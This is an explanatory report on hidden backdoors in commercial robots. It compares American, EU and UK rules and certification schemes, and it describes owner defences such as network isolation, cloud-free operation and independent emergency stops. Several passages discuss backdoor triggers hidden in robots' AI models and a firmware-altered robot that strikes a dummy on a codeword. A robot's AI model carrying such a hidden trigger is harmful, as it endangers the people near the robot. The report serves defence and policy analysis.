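The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the models in commercial robots have no backdoors. The investigators who found hidden control channels in Unitree's robots mostly read software and recorded network traffic, and neither method would reveal a trigger in a model's weights. Nobody appears to have published a systematic search of the models in commercial robots. There is an opportunity to plant a backdoor. Patel quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the Binghamton researchers, as saying that many robotics companies don't train their own language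 models and might use one that a third party has trained for kitchens or warehouses.

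## What do regulators and certifiers require, and what do they test?

Governments try to keep hidden remote control out of connected devices in two ways. Some exclude products based on where they were made, as the United States did with mobile robots in July 2026. Others set security requirements for each product regardless of who made it, as European law does. Exclusion involves no inspection, while checks under the product laws mostly cover ordinary security flaws and often rely on the maker's own claims. None of the schemes described here specifically requires a search for hidden triggers in a robot's AI model.

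### The American ban on new foreign-made robots

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC may not authorise new models of anything on its Covered List, which contains equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters to the list. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) explained that it cannot change the list on its own and had to carry out a decision made by a group of agencies convened by the White House.

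The FCC's Covered List originally named companies, such as Huawei and Hikvision. Since December 2025 it has also covered whole categories of foreign-produced goods, beginning with drones and consumer routers. Robots and inverters were the third and fourth categories added in eight months, according to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, an analysis by the American law firm Sidley.

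According to Steptoe, another law firm, the definition covers a robot that can move over the ground, works at a distance from its operator, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including its dock. The robot must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote commands. AI model weights count as software. The definition excludes road vehicles, drones, medical devices and stationary industrial robots.

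The FCC has confirmed that many robot vacuums and lawnmowers fit this description, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). American brands are also affected. FOX 4's *Robotic vacuums swept up in new US crackdown over national security risks* lists iRobot and SharkNinja among the big sellers and reports that most production takes place in China.

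The agencies cited three incidents, according to K&L Gates. The first, a flaw that exposed thousands of household robots in early 2026, matches the DJI Romo case. The second was the Bluetooth takeover of Unitree's robots in September 2025. The third was a possible pre-installed backdoor in robot dogs, evidently the tunnel in the Unitree Go1. Only the tunnel was a hidden function, while the other two were mistakes that a maker in any country could have made. Nobody has shown that a government exploited any of the three.

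The agencies also gave an economic reason, warning that foreign entities could disrupt supply chains "at a time of their choosing" (Deseret News, 2026). This concern would remain even if every imported robot were secure.

The ban applies only to new models. Owners can keep their robots, shops can continue to sell models that the FCC has already authorised, and the rule does not restrict what the federal government buys. A robot is also exempt if it counts as American under the Buy American rules. It must be made in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029.

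Suppose a maker builds a robot in the United States from $2,000 worth of components, of which $1,320 worth (66%) are American. The robot is exempt, and the other $680 could buy a foreign processor and a foreign cellular radio. A $20 radio would be only 1% of the total, but it could give someone access to the robot. Sidley notes that the test doesn't cover where the robot was designed, so its firmware and AI model could come from anywhere.

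Since 13 October, a separate FCC rule has barred new devices containing logic chips from certain companies on its Covered List, if the FCC would also refuse those companies authorisation for the finished device. The law firm Wiley reports in *Covered List Roundup* (2026) that the FCC has already blocked two products because they contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. The rule doesn't apply to chips from foreign companies not on the list.

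The FCC (2026) revised the inverter entry within a month, announcing on 20 August that the entry would cover only inverters designed to work in parallel with the public grid, since others can cause only local trouble. It also clarified that wired connections count, as do inverters built to accept a communication module later. These changes fit the danger well, because a hidden connection matters most where somebody could switch off many inverters at once. Inverters that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit are also exempt, but this exemption depends on who helped to make them and requires no examination of the device.

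### What an applicant has to hand over

The maker of a foreign-produced robot can apply for a conditional approval, which only the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, can grant. Applications must arrive by 1 January 2028. Steptoe divides the required information into three parts:

- The company must identify its directors, every owner with at least 5%, and any government that finances or influences it.
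- It must supply a full parts list, with the country of origin of the components, the design, the software and the firmware. It also has to say who is responsible for updates and which suppliers it could not replace.
- It must present a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States.

Sidley adds that the plan must state how many people the company will hire, how many square feet of factory space it will add and how much it will invest. A company officer certifies the application, and the company then reports quarterly. The department can end an approval and bar the company from ever reapplying.

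The requirements on Steptoe's list are disclosures and promises. None requires an applicant to submit a robot, its firmware, its source code or its AI model for testing. MacRumors' *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums, Threatening Future Matter and HomeKit Models* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that the process involves no investigation of security practices. K&L Gates likewise thinks the process centres on manufacturing commitments rather than a technical audit.

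The department may still examine some robots more closely, since it promises to assess national security risks. The law firm Fenwick expects officials to ask for more information, and Taft's *Robotics and Power Equipment Manufacturers Face Expanded FCC National Security Review Requirements* advises applicants to gather technical and cybersecurity material in advance. But the listed requirements include no mandatory test and no technical standard that a robot must meet.

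A buyer could still learn from the disclosures which company controls the updates, and an accurate parts list would reveal a cellular radio that was missing from the manual. But a maker that had planted a backdoor could omit it from the paperwork, and an honest maker might not know what a supplier's compiled firmware contains.

The review site Vacuum Wars has reported the first conditional approvals. In October the FCC also allowed hardware changes to a robot it had authorised before the ban. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received this waiver for its factory robots.

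The FCC has proposed further rules that would require companies to disclose lists of hardware and software components. K&L Gates reports that the same proposal would cut the number of foreign robots that can be imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40. The component lists would help auditors, but the import limit might keep American laboratories from getting unauthorised foreign models to take apart.

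### Software updates until 2029

FCC rules that took effect in December 2025 bar most changes, including security patches, to a device after it joins the Covered List. On the day of the robot ban, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended this restriction for robots and inverters that already had authorisation. Until at least 1 January 2029, their makers can supply software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, including updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep a device working with new operating systems.

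Without the waiver, a robot with a flaw like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up would have stayed open to attack. But an update can change almost anything a robot does, and the FCC generally requires no filing for minor changes. For larger changes it requires test results, but these concern the performance limits in its equipment rules, such as those on radio emissions, and wouldn't reveal a hidden command.

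The ban therefore does not protect against a bad update to robots already in people's homes. If the waiver ended without a replacement, the maker could no longer fix newly discovered flaws in those robots.

### What the product laws and certificates examine

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with software and a data connection, wherever they come from. From 11 September 2026, makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when makers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorised access, keep a list of each product's software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

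The Act also covers a cloud service if the maker is responsible for it and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. The Act would therefore cover an error like the one in SharkNinja's cloud.

For most products, the maker does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. The Act requires an independent assessment for some sensitive products, such as firewalls. Makers of smart locks and home security cameras can avoid one by following an approved standard. Breaching the main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives a careless company a good reason to test its products, but it would do less to deter a company acting on its government's orders.

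Since 1 August 2025, the EU's radio-equipment rules have required internet-connected radio devices to avoid harming networks, and many devices must also protect personal data. Makers usually show compliance using the EN 18031 standards. The maker documents the device's network services and security functions, and a tester checks the documents and tries the device. A network scan could reveal an undocumented service that waits for commands, like DARKLANTERN in the ZBT routers, but it would be less likely to reveal a program that occasionally connects to an outside server.

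British law requires much less. Since 29 April 2024 it has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products. Makers must also tell people how to report a security flaw and how long updates will continue. The password rule doesn't cover cryptographic keys, so it would presumably have allowed the identical Bluetooth keys in Unitree's robots.

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is mainly about preventing injuries. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a dangerous situation, and machines must keep a record of changes to their safety software. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. This could include a system that learns to detect people in a robot's path, but might not include a model that stops learning before it is sold. The regulation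 excludes most household appliances that other EU laws cover, so it matters more for a warehouse robot than for a vacuum.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer devices, which the FCC adopted in 2024. Accredited laboratories were to test each product together with the app and cloud service it needs. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC investigated its links with China. Concern about those links had delayed the main American testing scheme, and no product had received the label by the time the company withdrew.

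Evaluations under Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, can be much more thorough. From the fourth of its seven assurance levels upwards, the laboratory has access to source code and checks at least a sample of it against the design. For smartcards and security chips, evaluators also attack the hardware. But each certificate covers only a particular version of a defined product or component, so a robot maker could truthfully advertise a certified security chip even if nobody had evaluated the robot's cloud service or AI model.

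Blue UAS, the US military's list of approved drones, excludes drones with critical components from China and certain other countries, and its approval process includes a cybersecurity assessment. The FCC exempts drones on this list from its own ban until 1 January 2028. Mondaq (2026) dates the exemption to 7 January 2026. Sidley points out that ground robots have no equivalent, so their makers can't earn an automatic exemption by passing an assessment.

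The table shows which parts of a device each scheme normally covers:

| Scheme | Source code | Firmware | Chips | Cloud services | Updates | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US conditional approval | No | Origin disclosed | Origin disclosed | Not listed | Responsible company disclosed | Not listed |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not routinely | Yes, usually by the maker | As components | Yes, if a function needs them | Yes | As ordinary software |
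| EN 18031 | No | Behaviour tested | Known flaws | No | Update mechanism | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety software, if authorities ask | Safety functions | Safety functions | Links that affect safety | Changes to safety software | Some safety components |
| UK product security law | No | Default passwords | No | No | Support period disclosed | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | No | Behaviour tested | No | Yes | Yes | No |
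| Common Criteria | From level four | If included | If included | Rarely | Certified version only | No established method |
| Blue UAS | Unclear | Security assessment | Origin of critical parts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

A "yes" means that the scheme covers that part, but not that anybody searches it for a deliberate backdoor. For models, the EU's separate AI Act comes closest to requiring such a search. It requires measures against poisoned training data in high-risk systems, where appropriate, but doesn't prescribe a scan for triggers or set a minimum success rate for one.

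### The case for excluding products by origin

A test can't prove that a device has no backdoor, and its result may no longer apply after the next update. A maker that must obey its government could pass an honest inspection and be ordered a year later to misuse its update channel. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company could receive such an order even if its engineers are honest. Supporters of exclusion therefore care more about who can send commands and updates than about what an inspection finds.

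British experience partly supports them. Specialists at HCSEC examined Huawei's source code for years, yet in 2020 the government ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Acting before a product becomes common avoids the expense of removing it. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies praised the agency for acting before critical infrastructure came to depend on foreign robots. Boston Dynamics and the inverter maker Enphase also welcomed the decision, but they compete with imports and stand to gain from it.

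The American rule doesn't follow this argument closely. It applies regardless of the producer's nationality, although Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) predicts that it will affect China most. A German robot with no connection to China needs approval, while a Chinese-owned company that builds robots in the United States with enough American parts doesn't, even if staff in China write the software and send the updates. This could matter in practice because iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, now has a Chinese owner, according to MacRumors.

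The US Commerce Department's rule on connected cars is a better fit. According to Sidley, its restrictions depend on links to China or Russia and cover software as well as connectivity hardware. The rule phases them in by model year, whereas the robot ban took effect immediately.

Other governments can apply the same reasoning to American products, as China did when it questioned Nvidia about the H20.

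### The case for testing each product

A robot's country of origin doesn't show whether its software checks who is sending a command. The cloud error at SharkNinja, a Massachusetts company, put far more vacuums at risk than DJI's did, and the Vision 60 patrol robot from Ghost Robotics in Philadelphia didn't require a login for important controls. The ban will cover new Shark vacuums if SharkNinja makes them abroad, but making them in the United States wouldn't fix a cloud error.

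A basic test would cost little compared with moving a factory. The AI agent that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried took about seven hours to test three consumer robots. The Department of War could ask every applicant for a robot and its firmware and run at least that kind of test. Such a test probably wouldn't find a carefully hidden trigger, but it could catch shared keys and missing login checks, which have caused many of the known problems.

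Critics also want the restrictions to distinguish allies from rivals. The technology trade association CCIA argues on its site Project DisCo that equipment from a close ally doesn't pose the same risk as a rival's. It estimates that the FCC's recent origin-based restrictions could add about $4.4 billion in supply-chain costs over five years, and claims that narrower rules could achieve the same security for a fraction of that. The estimate covers more than robots, and CCIA has an interest in keeping supply chains open. A reply to Consumer Reports similarly asked for policies "focused on genuine security risks".

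Critics who call the ban industrial policy are largely right. The government lists supply chains among its reasons, and applicants have to promise American factories and jobs. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Tip of the Spear*, describe the Covered List as a way to restructure supply chains that is fast and hard to undo in court. A country may have good reasons to make its own robots, and wanting to do so doesn't make the security worries false. But a company can earn approval partly by investing in a factory, so approval is weak evidence that its robots have no backdoors.

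Congress has considered reviewing robots individually. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a bill proposed in June would add to the Covered List any robot that reviewers consider a threat or have not reviewed within a year. One sponsor, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese robots "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage". In July Robbins (2026), who heads an association of drone and robot makers, urged Congress to combine risk-based restrictions with investment in American industry.

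An automatic listing after a year would pressure makers to cooperate. It would also punish them for the reviewers' delays, and a robot could be banned without anyone having examined it. How much such a law would add to the present ban depends on whether reviewers would have to test the robot or could decide from its paperwork.

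## What protects a user when a backdoor cannot be ruled out?

An owner who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit what it could do. The main options are to restrict the robot's connections, do without its maker's cloud, remove or switch off radios and sensors, and put the emergency stop on hardware that the robot's software doesn't control. These measures work well against remote control and hidden data flows but poorly against a backdoor triggered by something the robot encounters in the room. Most of them also require the owner to give up something useful.

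### A separate network with approved connections

The owner can put the robot on its own separate network and set a firewall to block every connection except those on an approved list. An intruder who gets into the robot then can't use it to reach the owner's other computers, and the robot can't contact a server that isn't on the list. In CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, Tomáš Jochman calls this the most reasonable choice for most organisations with a Unitree G1. He also recommends recording the robot's traffic from its first start-up, which shows what the robot tries to contact.

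Some household devices need very few of the connections they make. Palmese, Mandalari and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway*, blocked one destination at a time for eight devices and checked whether each device still worked. An Amazon Echo Dot speaker needed only two of the 50 destinations it contacted, and the other 48 accounted for 92.6% of its traffic. They tested no robots. They also checked only selected functions, so they could have counted a server that supplies security updates as unnecessary.

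Approved lists also need upkeep. Palmese and colleagues consider them often incomplete or out of date, and instead trained a program to recognise necessary destinations from traffic patterns. But the earlier study *Blocking without Breaking* (2021) found no change in devices' unnecessary destinations over six months. A list is safer against a backdoor because it blocks new addresses until somebody approves them, even if that breaks a feature. A trained program might misclassify a hidden connection as necessary and let it through.

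A list of approved connections does not stop a backdoor that uses one of them. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* describes the engineer whose vacuum stopped working after he blocked its telemetry but left its update servers open. The vacuum repeatedly worked at a service centre, where the network blocked nothing. He later found a shutdown command in its logs, timed to the moment it failed. If his account is right, the maker could still control the vacuum after he blocked some of the company's servers.

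The firewall has to be trustworthy too, so an affected Zbtlink router can't serve as the firewall. TechRadar reports that VulnCheck advised owners who kept one of these routers to put it behind strict controls on outgoing traffic.

### Running without the maker's cloud

Blocking all the maker's servers removes that control channel for the maker, intruders and governments alike. The engineer got his vacuum to run without outside servers, but only after taking it apart and changing its software. Valetudo, a free program, replaces the cloud service on many robot vacuums with one that runs on the vacuum itself. Installing it usually requires root access, which ordinary owners don't have.

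Keeping a device offline disables any function that runs on the maker's servers. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) notes that voice control through Amazon's Alexa stops working without the internet, and proposes offline speech recognition instead. Jochman similarly suggests running the G1's speech and vision models on a nearby computer, which someone has to buy and maintain.

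Cloud-free operation does not stop a backdoor that needs no message from the internet. According to heise online's *39C3*, the security group Darknavy altered a robot's firmware and, in December 2025, showed the robot punching a test dummy when given a codeword. A timer or a trigger in an AI model would also work offline.

### Radios, cameras and microphones

A cellular link bypasses the home firewall, so the owner has to cut it by removing the SIM card or the modem, which may disable theft tracking and void the warranty. The owner can do this only if they know the modem exists. Removing either part does not stop a backdoor that uses Bluetooth or Wi-Fi.

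A physical switch can cut the power to a camera or microphone so that no software can turn it back on. The Librem 5, a phone from the American company Purism, has separate switches for its cellular modem, for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and for its cameras and microphone. A robot with such switches would still need its camera on to navigate, so the switches would not stop a backdoor that records while the robot is working and sends the recording later.

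Other sensors also reveal information. The G1 has a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and Jochman warns that its scans show the layout of a building. In 2020 Sriram Sami and colleagues used a robot vacuum's lidar to detect the tiny vibrations that speech causes in nearby objects, and identified spoken digits about 90% of the time. Long-term records of joint movements can also reveal people's routines.

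### Emergency stops and force limits on separate hardware

On a wheeled robot, an emergency stop can be a switch that cuts power to the motors, and no software can override it. A walking robot falls over if it loses power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's emergency stop must instead start a fallback program that keeps the robot balanced until it is standing safely.

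*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely independent stop system that Siemens engineers built for a G1 humanoid robot. The robot moved small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. If someone crossed a light barrier or pressed a button, a separate safety controller sent the robot a stop message by radio. The robot also had to stop if the radio link failed. The team broke the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

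The stopping time determines how far away people must stay. The standard formula is

S = K · T + C,

where S is the distance from the barrier to the hazard, K a person's assumed approach speed, T the stopping time and C an allowance for reaching through the barrier. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case T of about 1.1 seconds. With the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, K · T is about 1.8 metres, more than the short side of the work area. The robot might also be walking towards the person.

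In an ordinary machine, the last part of the emergency stop is a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power. Siemens calculates that this kind of emergency stop has 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of operation. In the G1, the last part is a program on the robot's own computer that signals the balancing software to stop. Ding and colleagues have no failure rate for this program and don't claim that the whole system could be certified. They studied faults rather than attacks, but a backdoor with root access to that computer could presumably make it ignore the stop message.

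A program for stopping safely can also fail without any attack. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes one that brought a simulated G1 to a stop in 96.4% of 179,650 cases and failed in about 6,500. A switch that cuts the battery is still useful as a last resort if people stay far enough away that the robot won't hit them when it falls.

Separate electronics can also limit the current to each motor. Torque, or turning force, is roughly proportional to current, so

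F = k · I / r,

where F is the force at the robot's hand, k the joint's torque per ampere, I the current and r the distance from joint to hand. If k is 2 newton-metres per ampere, the limit is 10 amperes and r is 0.4 metres, the hand can push with at most 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. This holds whatever the software does. But the limit doesn't determine how hard a fast-moving arm will hit somebody, and a humanoid's legs need far more torque just to stand. It also fails against a backdoor that causes harm through gentle movements, which plan-checking software might catch.

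### A humanoid at a university

ZHAW, the Zurich university whose G1 has no internet connection, applies several of these measures. Jorge Pena Queralta said in a ZHAW interview in March 2026 that the robot is the EDU version, which has a second computer that staff can fully access and use to control the robot. He said they never leave it unattended and store it securely, because someone could otherwise access its network ports.

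Keeping the robot offline blocks a tunnel like the one in the Unitree Go1, as well as the telemetry found in other G1s. Mayoral-Vilches found that a supervising program restarted the telemetry programs, so switching them off would not have been enough. He thought this was meant to stop owners from interfering, although such supervisors are also commonly used to restart software after a crash. He concluded that only complete isolation could guarantee that no data leaves. An isolated robot might still store data and send it if somebody connected it later, for example during a repair.

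Isolating a robot from the network does not stop an attack from Bluetooth range. Five months after the interview, Laflamme published his takeover of the G1 EDU. Paganini explains that the attacker could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network the attacker controlled, so keeping it off the university's network would not have helped. The attacker, not the robot, contacted Unitree's cloud to get the robot's key, so Unitree's repair to its cloud helped to protect offline robots too. The university's access to the second computer doesn't solve the problem either because, according to The Hacker News, the attack reached the computer that controls the robot's movements.

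A trigger in an AI model would also still work on an isolated robot. The vision model could, for example, react to an object on a laboratory bench without a network connection. ZHAW can choose which models run on the second computer, but not what is in Unitree's own software. Supervision helps only if somebody can stop the robot in time.

Keeping a robot offline provides this protection but also blocks automatic updates, remote support and any AI features that run in the cloud. A laboratory that needs any of these could follow Jochman's advice and let selected traffic out through a monitored server. Some universities already have staff for such work. Boston University's *Secure Device Networking* service, for example, restricts connections to vulnerable devices while preserving the access they need. Few households could set this up themselves.

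Changing the robot's firmware might remove the telemetry and the Bluetooth software. Jochman considers this the most demanding option because the owner loses the warranty, the official app and Unitree's updates, and has to maintain the software themselves.

### Whether to install updates

ZHAW's set-up also keeps the robot offline, so it won't download security updates. On 1 September 2026 Unitree released firmware that reportedly blocks Laflamme's attack. Without it, the robot may remain open to a publicly documented attack, but installing it lets Unitree change the robot, so any earlier inspection no longer applies.

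Delaying updates is a compromise, and Ruter planned to delay and inspect them for its Yutong buses. A delay gives other people time to find a problem. The backdoored version of xz came out on 24 February 2024 and an engineer exposed it on 29 March, so a six-week delay would have kept it out. The same delay would not have protected customers of the American software company SolarWinds, which unknowingly sent out backdoored updates from March 2020 that nobody exposed until December. Waiting doesn't help against an update made for a single customer.

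Delaying updates is also risky. Laflamme published his method five days before Unitree's update, so waiting six weeks to install the update would have left robots exposed until mid-October.

Whether to install an update depends on what it repairs. If an attacker needs the internet to exploit the flaw, the owner of an isolated robot can usually delay the update. If the flaw is in Bluetooth, it is generally better to install the update quickly, because the flaw certainly exists and a malicious update is only a possibility. Refusing updates protects against a maker that turns hostile later, or someone who steals its signing key. It does little against a maker that was dishonest from the start, since the original software could already contain a backdoor. An owner who seriously suspects that should replace the robot.

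Makers could ease the conflict by releasing security fixes separately from new features, as signed files that owners can install offline. These smaller updates would also be easier to inspect.

### Open designs and independent suppliers

Open hardware is equipment whose maker publishes the design files so that others can inspect, build and change it. Someone who builds a robot from these files can leave out the Bluetooth radio. Open designs have worked in research. Dozens of laboratories have used iCub, a child-sized humanoid from the Italian Institute of Technology. In 2025 engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, published Berkeley Humanoid Lite, which costs less than $5,000 to build from 3D-printed and widely available parts. But these are research machines, and they rely on commercial chips whose circuits the builder can't inspect, so an open design doesn't protect against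 a hardware trojan. It also doesn't protect against a backdoor in a model that the owner downloads.

Buying parts from independent suppliers makes a robot safer only if the parts can limit one another. Without such limits, mixing suppliers makes it less safe. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance of having planted a backdoor. If an attacker would need backdoors in both the main computer and a separate force limiter, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If the robot has parts from ten suppliers and a backdoor in any one part gives full control, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

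An article in The Robot Report argues for the opposite approach, in which one company takes responsibility for the whole robot, as Apple does for its devices. It warns that a company building on another company's hardware inherits vulnerabilities it can't fix. This is a good argument about accidental flaws, but the owner would have to trust one company with everything.

The Siemens experiment shows how far engineers have taken the alternative with a humanoid. It combined a Unitree robot with a light barrier from the German company SICK and a Siemens safety controller. The barrier and controller came from suppliers independent of the robot's maker, but the robot's own computer did not. The team has not yet measured how often the system stops the robot unnecessarily or how stopping distance changes with speed.

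Different brands may use the same supplier. According to 80 Level's *Programmer discovers his smart vacuum was spying on him*, the engineer with the disabled vacuum reported that the same hardware is in products from Xiaomi, Wyze, Viomi and Proscenic. Different models from one maker can also share weaknesses, such as the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids. A buyer who wants independent parts has to find out who made the circuit boards and who wrote the firmware.
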